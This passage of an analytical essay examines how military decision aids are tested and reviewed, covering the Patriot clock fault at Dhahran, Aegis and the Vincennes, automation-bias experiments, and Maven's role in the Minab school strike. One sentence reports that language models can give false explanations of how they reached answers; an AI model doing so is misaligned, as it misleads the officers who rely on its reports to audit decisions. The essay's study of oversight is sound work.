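Testers can try a small set of cases instead of every combination. With 20 conditions, eight well-chosen cases cover every pair of values at least once, but they can miss faults that appear only when three conditions combine. In the artillery example, the second, third, fifth and eighth rows cover every pair but miss both the gap and the contradiction.

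A software solver can do better by searching for a case that satisfies two rules at once, without going through the whole list. The system described in *GURU* (2026), which automates engineering and operations work, uses a solver where its rules interact. People still have to tell the solver which actions are incompatible.

### From past cases to real crews

Replaying old cases is a fair test only if the rule's authors did not build the rule from them, and even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If a rule gives a wrong answer in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is

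0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 error-free replays of past cases, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These results apply to future cases only if they resemble the past ones.

Invented cases can fill some of the gap, but test designers often make them too easy. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, recounts how congressional auditors criticised the Aegis tests that preceded the *Vincennes* disaster because threats came only from a predictable area and the crew could tell an attack was about to start when aircraft left the range. A harder test would include long hours in which nothing happens, friendly aircraft with failed transponders, and an opposing team that has read the rules.

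The people who will use an aid should test it. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. User tests had found the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the interface anyway.

CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context a unit may use an AI decision aid. It also wants operators in lethal work to pass examinations, units to recertify regularly, and a designated officer to record both software flaws and user mistakes. These measures suit rule-based aids too. For example, an artillery headquarters might authorise its rules for one sector until the end of the month, then check them again with an updated list of schools.

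Such work needs staff, but the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports this finding from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending and programmes for Congress. In the office's plan, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. The council meant to help the services share lessons did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

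### How written rules go wrong

Brittleness is the best-known fault of written rules, and fixing it takes a lot of work. For every new weapon or enemy habit, somebody has to question experts, write down what they know and check it against the existing rules. A new rule can conflict with any existing one, and the officer who wrote the earlier rule may have left the army.

Correct rules can also fail because of stale inputs. A rule that protects hospitals may not protect a new one if its list of hospitals is out of date. Sometimes the rule and inputs are both right, but the software does not compute what its designers intended.

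On 25 February 1991, a software fault of this kind contributed to one of the worst American losses of the Gulf War. A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the computer's clock.

After Patriot's radar detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will appear next and processes only that part of the radar beam, known as the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One-tenth has an endless expansion in binary, just as one-third has in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Each tick therefore lost about 0.00000009537 seconds. A hundred hours contain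 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

For a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second, the range gate would be off by

0.3433 × 2,000 ≈ 687 metres.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These are GAO's figures. The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the same document gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The conclusion holds at either speed, because Patriot loses its target after about 20 hours of running and the battery had been running for more than 100.

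The Army had most of the information it needed two weeks earlier. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, so simple proportion gives the time limit:

8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours.

Army officials did not make this calculation. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long, since the designers had expected Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An order to restart every eight hours would have given the battery a chance to intercept the Scud.

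The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on wartime transport. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, dates the arrival of the software tape in Saudi Arabia to 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to cross the country.

The clock was deterministic, so an engineer with the code could have calculated the error to the metre before the battery left the United States, but nobody did so in time to help the soldiers in the barracks. An endurance test would have exposed the fault, but the Army did not run one until after the war. Data recorders could also have helped. The Israelis had attached them to their Patriots, but American commanders had refused to, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down.

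### Why the fault reached the battery

Ding blames the distance between the soldiers who use military software and the contractors who write it. The Pentagon has usually bought software in a fixed sequence, the waterfall model. Officials set the requirements, the contractor designs and builds the system, and users try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. Users get confusing screens, developers never hear how soldiers will use the system, and the faults that testing reveals often go unfixed. At Dhahran, the developers had not expected a crew to leave the computer on for four days.

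Aegis had a similar history. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its contractor, RCA, had served on ships with earlier systems and argued hard for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not include one, and the *Vincennes* crew later had to work out the rate from successive altitude readings. Jaffe recalls that the Navy would review a requirements document and then hold a single meeting of a few hours.

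For contrast, Ding describes the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed the flight-planning tool in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, engineers made several repairs within 12 hours. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the operation.

This is a convincing account of how the accidents happened, but it cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk. Ding chose three accidents and one success, added Dhahran as an illustration, and did not count the waterfall systems that have worked safely. Ding acknowledges that Kabul was a single 17-day operation. Ding also argues that better Army organisation could not have prevented the Dhahran disaster. This is doubtful, because the warning of 21 February needed only to state a number of hours.

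Frequent revision is also risky because a new version can break something that used to work. Programmers changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict. A unit that often revises its rules should keep all its old test cases and rerun them after every change.

### How learned models fail

CSET's 2025 framework for AI decision aids covers a system's scope, its data and how people work with it. An earlier version, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), gives examples of narrow and broad scope. A tool that uses an image to work out which ground a sniper could see performs one task, so engineers can test it thoroughly. A chatbot that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones has no obvious limit to its scope, and its users will probably use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

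Even a narrow model can fail when it is used in a new place. A model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston might not work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. It might still give confident answers, so operators may not notice the drop in accuracy.

Data about war are scarce, and enemies deliberately distort them. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. CADET's developers, for example, adjusted its loss estimates to match officers' opinions.

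Language models can also generate false explanations of how they reached their answers. A rule-based program may give a wrong answer, but its log, if it keeps one, lists the rules it applied.

In September 2026, Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, testified at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. He was concerned that modern AI systems work by statistical inference, so small changes in the input can affect the result, and that this complicates a later audit (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

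Small changes can also reverse the result of a written rule. Under a 500-metre rule, the answer changes when a target is 501 metres from a school instead of 499. But everyone can see where that boundary lies. A learned classifier might change its label from "school" to "warehouse" after a slight change in the light, and nobody could have said beforehand where the boundary was.

Investigators can still audit a learned model if the army saves the exact model, its settings and the input. They can then usually run the case again and get the same answer, which shows what the system did but often not why. The audit is much harder if the supplier has replaced the model, so contracts should require suppliers to keep old versions available. Retraining the model to correct one mistake may also change its answers in other cases.

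### Whether rules are always easier to explain

According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Aegis and Patriot run on deterministic if-then code, so engineers can trace why an input produced an output and could understand even the systems' accidents afterwards. ARI contrasts them with learned models, which lack this traceability.

The claim is right about a short rule such as the checkpoint tree, but it is weaker for a system with thousands of rules. Two thousand rules form 1,999,000 pairs, and any pair might interact. An engineer with a complete log can trace one decision through the program afterwards. Predicting what all the rules will do together is much harder, and the crew may have less than a minute to understand the result.

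Investigators still disagree about why the crew of the *Vincennes* reported that an Iranian airliner was descending, even though every line of the Aegis code may have been traceable. According to Ding, Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, which another ship had entered for it. When the crew asked about the old number, 4474, the computer had already assigned it to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The crew would then have received accurate data showing a descent, but for the wrong aircraft. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed this sequence. Others think the crew mistook falling distances for falling altitudes.

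Some learned models are easy to understand. Dawes's formulas for predicting grades had weights fitted to data, and anyone could read them. A three-question decision tree is equally readable whether an officer or an algorithm chose the questions. How explainable a model is depends at least as much on its size and on record-keeping as on whether people wrote its rules.

### Letting a model propose and rules check

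Many designers now combine learned models, which are good at recognising objects and drafting plans, with rules, which are good at enforcing definite limits. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for business software, a probabilistic model can make proposals but cannot prove them, and a rules engine can only verify them. CADET is a counterexample, since its rules proposed hundreds of activities. But a language model can make proposals about far more subjects, which makes the combination attractive.

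In a command post, a learned model might suggest a target or a plan, and a program would then check it against written rules before it reached a radio or a weapon.

| Check | What the program compares | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data | When the sensor took the image and when the shells would land | A recent picture of a decoy |
| Protected sites | The target's position and a list of schools, hospitals and places of worship | A clinic that opened last week |
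| Authority | The approving officer's powers and those the strike requires | An authorised officer who has not read the file |
| Feasibility | The plan's timings and the real distances, fuel and units | A workable plan with the wrong aim |

The checks need sources of information that are independent of the model. If the protected-sites rule relies on the model's label for a building, a wrong label makes both the model and the rule fail. Two missile-warning sensors that share a computer have the same weakness.

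The checker must also be rule-based. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten written rules of engagement for a language model at a checkpoint, then uses a second language model to validate the first one's decisions. The second model may catch many violations, but it can misread a rule, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a program that compares two numbers. Some of the rules are also too vague for such a program to check. One requires "current sensor data" before any potentially harmful action but sets no maximum age for the data.

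By contrast, the drone-landing system *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) uses a language model only before flight, to draft possible rules from experts' constraints and past failures. The developers run the drafts in simulation, and experts keep control of the final logic. In flight, a neural network interprets the camera image, and the written rules determine whether a site is safe and record the facts behind the answer. Drafting rules this way could greatly reduce the work of writing procedures, which was CADET's biggest burden, provided that the experts read the drafts carefully.

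### A rule about the age of data

To replace "current" with a number, a commander might order that no shells may land on a target more than ten minutes after a sensor last saw it. Suppose a drone photographs a bunker at 14:00. The picture reaches headquarters at 14:04, an officer approves the strike at 14:09, and the shells would land at 14:12. The picture's age on impact would be

14:12 − 14:00 = 12 minutes,

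so the program blocks the strike and asks for a new picture. Two easy programming mistakes would let it through. A program that measured the age at approval would get nine minutes, and one that counted from the picture's arrival at headquarters would get eight.

A ten-minute limit may suit a bunker but is far too long for a missile launcher on a lorry. At 10 metres per second, the lorry could drive 6 kilometres in ten minutes. If the shells are effective within 100 metres of the aiming point, the lorry could leave the area in 10 seconds, so the firing crew needs continuous tracking. The limit should therefore depend on how quickly the target, or the people around it, can move.

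The check cannot detect that the bunker is a decoy, that the model has mistaken a water tank for a bunker, or that a family arrived at 14:01. If the drone's clock is five minutes fast, the program will calculate an age of seven minutes for a picture that is twelve minutes old and approve the strike. The picture may be new while the database entry listing the building as a bunker is ten years old. Each fact that justifies the strike therefore needs its own date, and the program should block the strike if any date is missing.

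A strict limit has a drawback too. If most strikes come 12 minutes after the picture is taken, the rule will block most of them, and officers will soon press the commander to relax it. Before agreeing, the commander should find out whether a faster link to the drone would solve the problem.

### What evaluations have found

Designs that combine rules with learned models are more common than good tests of them in military command. Park and colleagues, who propose one for planning, note that public evaluations of complete systems remain limited. The clearest figure comes from *GURU*, whose rules engine checks every consequential action before the system carries it out. When the developers removed this layer, compliance fell by 13 percentage points. The result supports combining rules with learned models, but it comes from engineering and operations work rather than military command.

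Tests of language models without a separate rule layer show how much such a layer might improve them. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models on compliance with the law of armed conflict across 136 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0% and Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, 31.0%. Decisions became much worse in cities and mountains, or when one side was far stronger than the other. Newer models have since overtaken the leaders in this test. The small model's score may matter more for use in the field, because a headquarters that loses its network has to use whatever model fits on its own computers.

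In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and found "critical gaps". The questions test whether a model knows the rules, so a model could pass and still break them in a long planning task.

Newer evaluations are designed to resemble real planning work more closely. *MA-Bench* (2026) grades operational planning against criteria written by experts, gives no credit for fluent prose, and lets serious errors override the rest of the score. It notes that COA-GPT's developers judged plans by the results of simulated battles, not by whether they followed doctrine. Both measures are useful because a plan can follow doctrine and still lose a simulated battle, or win one while breaking an order.

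*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026) examines how to check the actions of language-model agents while they run. Whether an action complies with the rules may depend on where something is, what has already happened and what a message means. For example, a program can easily check whether a drone is outside a hospital's boundary and whether a commander has approved the strike since the target last changed. It is much harder to write a rule that determines whether a message reveals secret information.

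Compliance with the rules alone is a poor measure of a combined system, because a checker that blocked every action would score perfectly. Testers should run the same cases with and without the rules, and count both the harmful and the useful actions that the rules stop. In the artillery headquarters, they would count the schools that would have been hit without the rules and the troops under attack whose fire support the rules delayed.

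## Making human review effective

A program can stop a strike only for reasons that someone has written down, so armies also require an officer to approve the strike. This approval means little if the officer has no way to find a mistake. The log entry is the same whether the officer examined the evidence or approved the strike without reading it.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program recommends shelling a building that it labels an ammunition store, and a captain has to approve the strike. If the screen shows only the label and the coordinates, the captain can't check whether the label is right. A recent photograph or a call to a nearby patrol would give the captain information that has not passed through the program. The captain also needs time to consider it, and enough training to know what an ammunition store looks like from above and where the program tends to go wrong.

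Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, found that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

The captain must also have the authority to refuse. If only the colonel can reject a target, the guns must wait while the captain refers any doubts up the chain of command. Refusing should not damage the captain's career either, but this is hard to arrange because rejecting a real ammunition store causes a visible delay, while approving an ordinary warehouse by mistake may never be discovered. A commander could ask a second officer to recheck a random sample of approvals and refusals to find both kinds of mistake.

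Some cases have no clear answer, and people with an AI adviser seem reluctant to admit it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. The captain's screen should therefore offer "cannot tell" beside "approve" and "reject". If the captain chooses it, the program should hold the strike until somebody finds better evidence.

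### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag). Experiments mostly measure errors of commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people accept it.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, a paper mainly concerned with military systems, warned that decision-support systems are particularly vulnerable to ethical problems of automation and accountability. Time pressure was an obvious worry. In *Effects of Time Pressure*, an experiment from Cummings's laboratory at MIT, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan missile strikes by matching missiles with missions, and changed the time requirements near the end. They expected people to rely more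 on the automation to cope with the extra work. Later experiments on other tasks only partly support this idea.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

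People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was highest, at 25%, for people with a moderate background in AI, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

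The best evidence about military people comes from a repeat of this experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the young civilians 9.0%. These figures include rounds where the advice was right. It was wrong in only about half of them, so the rates when it was wrong were about twice as high. A regression that adjusted for age, sex, AI background and skill in the practice rounds estimated those rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

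Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44–45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more than they accept bad advice. This figure looks doubtful. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

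The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs about equally often for both. It is unclear whether West Point taught the cadets to consider testing or admits people who already do. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

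### Chatbots and time limits

People follow wrong advice much more often when they can ask for an answer before working one out. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave members of the public reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give sometimes the right answer and sometimes the tempting one. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Participants with the chatbot were also nearly 12 points more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

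| Experiment | Participants | Condition | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | Own answer first, easy aircraft | 8% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 young civilians | Own answer first, easy aircraft | 18% |
| Shaw and Nave | University laboratory participants | Puzzles, no time limit | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave | Laboratory and online participants | Puzzles, 30-second limit | 72% |
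| Shaw and Nave | Online participants | Puzzles, with payment and feedback | 58% |

The two groups of figures are not directly comparable. Shaw and Nave count only cases in which people chose to consult the chatbot, and they designed its wrong answers to be tempting. None of the participants in the table was a serving officer.

The time limit made little difference in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, where participants followed wrong advice 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% of the time when they had 30 seconds. But the opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites the same research as evidence that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI. That figure pools all three experiments, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

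The pooled analysis compares people who followed the wrong advice with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle. Under the time limit, the share who rejected the advice and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points, while the share who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8. So the limit mostly kept people from finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. This matters less for an officer reviewing a strike, who can refuse a doubtful target without working out what the building really is.

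Other experiments on time pressure also have mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology images with AI advice. Under time pressure, the weight they gave the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (*p* = 0.017), on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI advice more readily when they had more time. Extra time can help reviewers who use it to check something, but it can also give them longer to be persuaded by a recommendation.

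### When the pair does worse than the machine

An officer working with a program may do worse than the program alone, although people often assume otherwise. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, and attributes this to people following bad recommendations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because someone who followed every recommendation would do as well as the AI. Some people must also have rejected good advice, like the clinicians who saw a rule's diagnoses and still scored lower than the rule.

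Shaw and Nave's figures show how narrow the useful range can be. If the chatbot is right in a share *a* of cases, the pair's accuracy is

0.710 × *a* + 0.315 × (1 − *a*).

When the chatbot is right 50% of the time, the pair scores 51% and the unaided person scores 46%. When the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the pair scores only 67%, so people would do much better to copy the chatbot every time. On these figures, the pair beats both partners only when the chatbot is right between 36% and 52% of the time. Real users would probably consult a more reliable chatbot more often, which would raise the pair's score. But the calculation shows why adding a reviewer to an accurate system can make results worse.

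Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information the machine lacks, such as what a patrol beside a target building can see. Review may be worth having even if it makes decisions slightly less accurate overall, as long as the reviewer reliably prevents the worst mistakes, such as hitting a school.

### Do explanations and simple rules help?

Showing reviewers the machine's reasons can backfire, because a well-written explanation can make a wrong answer convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on its predictions more. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

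*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task from scratch. This favours short written rules, which make answers easier to check. If a program reports that it cleared a target because no school stands within 500 metres, a captain with an up-to-date map can check that in a few seconds. The captain has nothing as definite to check if the program reports that a building's "pattern of activity is consistent with military use".

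There is still no good evidence that officers are less prone to automation bias with a written rule than with a neural network. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted rule-based software. A readable rule may also lead a captain to confirm that the program applied the 500-metre limit correctly without asking whether its list of schools is complete.

### How many minutes each target gets

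On the first day of its war with Iran, 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets. An article in War on the Rocks divides the day by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each decision. The general formula is

minutes per target = reviewers × 1,440 / targets per day,

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day and each reviewer is a post that somebody staffs continuously. One such post has 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Twenty posts have about 29 minutes each, though staffing them in eight-hour shifts takes sixty people. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after one month at 13,000 targets, or about 430 a day, which would give twenty posts a little over an hour for each.

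The 86-second figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long anyone spent on a target. Staffs also prepare many targets beforehand. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the United States has compiled target lists over decades, and that reviewers normally look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If twenty posts spent 30 days preparing 1,000 targets, they would have more than 14 hours for each.

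An average review time can also hide a bottleneck. If twenty analysts spend half an hour on each target but one commander has to approve all 1,000 during a 12-hour shift, the commander has 43 seconds for each. Reviewing targets early has a different weakness, since a thorough review done five years ago doesn't help if the building has changed since.

### Twenty people for two thousand

People who argue for faster targeting often cite a comparison involving the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022, twenty people using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven combines satellite images, reports and other data, and passes on the staff's decisions. The corps's first experiment with it, in 2020, had not gone especially well.

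A hundredfold reduction in staff is impressive even if the figure is rough, but the comparison was not controlled. The two groups worked 19 years apart with different networks, sensors and weapons, and unlike the earlier group, an American corps in 2022 was not invading a country. The comparison also covers only staff and output, so it does not show whether the smaller group made more or fewer mistakes.

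Many of the 2,000 staff probably spent their time moving information between systems, and that work isn't worth restoring. But some of them would have had a chance to notice that a target looked wrong. An army that cuts its staff a hundredfold should decide who will now look for such errors, and could use some of the labour it has saved for this.

### Lavender

The most widely discussed account of human review becoming a formality concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Keating summarises an investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972*, which reported that early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions, even though the system made errors as much as 10% of the time.

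The Israeli military denied the central claims when the investigation appeared in April 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military did not use AI to identify people as terrorists, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early accounts that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the review records. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, slowing the operators down would not have solved the problem. A commander who accepts a 10% chance of naming the wrong person has made the most important judgement before any operator sees a name, just as the air-defence commander does when choosing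 the settings.

### The school at Minab

On the same day that the United States struck its first thousand targets in Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children, though other counts differ somewhat.

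Some of the facts do not depend on anonymous officials. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

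The account of how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed people familiar with the investigation, which the Pentagon has not released. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The analyst used a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff looked at the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. The targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old images.

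The site was then entered into Maven as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Target lists that had taken staff hours to prepare in past conflicts now took minutes. The officials said some personnel at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they did, this was an error of omission, in which people did not look for a problem because they thought the software would find it.

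Other safeguards were weak too. The Pentagon had cut the staff working to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90%, leaving one of ten at Central Command, and no one from this staff reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and nobody knows whether one would have found the mistake. American doctrine also has an optional step, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called skipping it on the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable", but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

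People still disagree about who or what was to blame. President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible and later said that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list and say AI would have been unlikely to make such an error, since even an internet search could have found the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault and that it is not responsible for the underlying data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school independently. A former defence official cited by Gupta warns against assuming that Maven nominated the school at all, because it had probably been on American target lists for years.

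These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and the software then carried it through a faster process in which fewer people were likely to question it. More review time would not have helped much if the reviewers had spent it reading the same database, but a reviewer with a current photograph might have found the error in a few minutes.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays another Bloomberg report, says that Central Command has made dozens of changes to Maven and added public data on where civilians are, and that AI now checks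 what a building is used for. Some officials and experts privately warn that the chance of a similar strike remains high.

No public figures exist on how many errors the new function catches or misses. It could have helped at Minab, where public evidence contradicted the database. But it also gives personnel a better reason to expect Maven to warn them, and some relied on Maven to do so even before the function existed. Central Command should therefore tell its reviewers which kinds of error the function misses and still require somebody to look at a recent image.

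### Comparing the remedies

The new function in Maven criticises targets instead of proposing them. The War on the Rocks article suggests going further, with an AI that continually tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This arrangement has an advantage because an officer who has already made a plan knows enough to judge the criticism. The evidence for it in military command is so far anecdotal. Its main drawbacks are false alarms, which lead people to ignore the system, and false reassurance when it raises no objection. The same article warns that questioning the machine's reasoning can also use up the time the machine saves.

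Having the officer decide first has better experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. For a fixed target, an analyst could write down what the building appears to be in a new photograph before seeing its database label. If the analyst writes "school" and the database says "naval facility", the program holds the strike. At five minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, or three and a half posts staffed around the clock for a day, which is little time for a planned attack.

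Having reviewers make an initial decision before they see the machine's advice is less suitable when a target may escape or fire within minutes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice first. People who decide first may also keep a wrong answer when the machine is right.

Showing the age of the data is easy. If the images of Minab really were seven years old, even a two-year limit would have stopped the strike until somebody obtained a new one. But updating old data can be slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets. A strict limit could therefore remove much of a target list on the first day of an unexpected war, though it is easier to justify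 when a government chooses when to attack.

Designers can also prompt reviewers to think, but the wording matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts on people checking AI-generated plans and drafts for writing projects. They judged the work most accurately when the prompts made them examine its assumptions, but "what if" prompts made them less accurate than no prompt. For a strike, a useful question might be "What makes you think this building is still military?"

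Another remedy is to insert deliberate errors and see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers indirect support. When participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right, they rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%. Inserted errors would give reviewers similarly prompt feedback, which real strikes rarely provide. But participants still followed most of the wrong advice, and the experiment combined payment with feedback, so the effect of feedback alone is unknown.

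For a list of 1,000 targets, checking 50 inserted errors would take 5% of the reviewers' time, or one of twenty continuously staffed posts. The commander would learn how often the reviewers catch that kind of mistake. A fake target must never be able to reach a weapon, so it would be much safer to run these tests in rehearsals or on a separate copy of the system. Reviewers who caught 45 of 50 false labels might still miss a kind of error nobody had thought to insert.

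The most expensive remedy is to limit the pace. If a commander decides that each target needs an hour and has twenty continuous posts, the limit is

20 × 1,440 / 60 = 480 targets per day.

The commander could then strike fewer targets on the first day, assign more reviewers or begin the review earlier. Striking fewer targets could give the enemy time to move or fire missiles that an earlier attack would have destroyed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory, and the Iran war supports that view. The evidence that slower review prevents mistakes is weaker. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice.

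A cap should therefore apply mainly to targets that can wait. A building will usually still be there in an hour, so officers have time to get a new photograph, an independent description and a machine's objections. When a launcher is preparing to fire, officers may have only a minute, so the commander should decide beforehand what evidence they must see and what happens if it does not arrive.

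## Assigning legal duties and command responsibility

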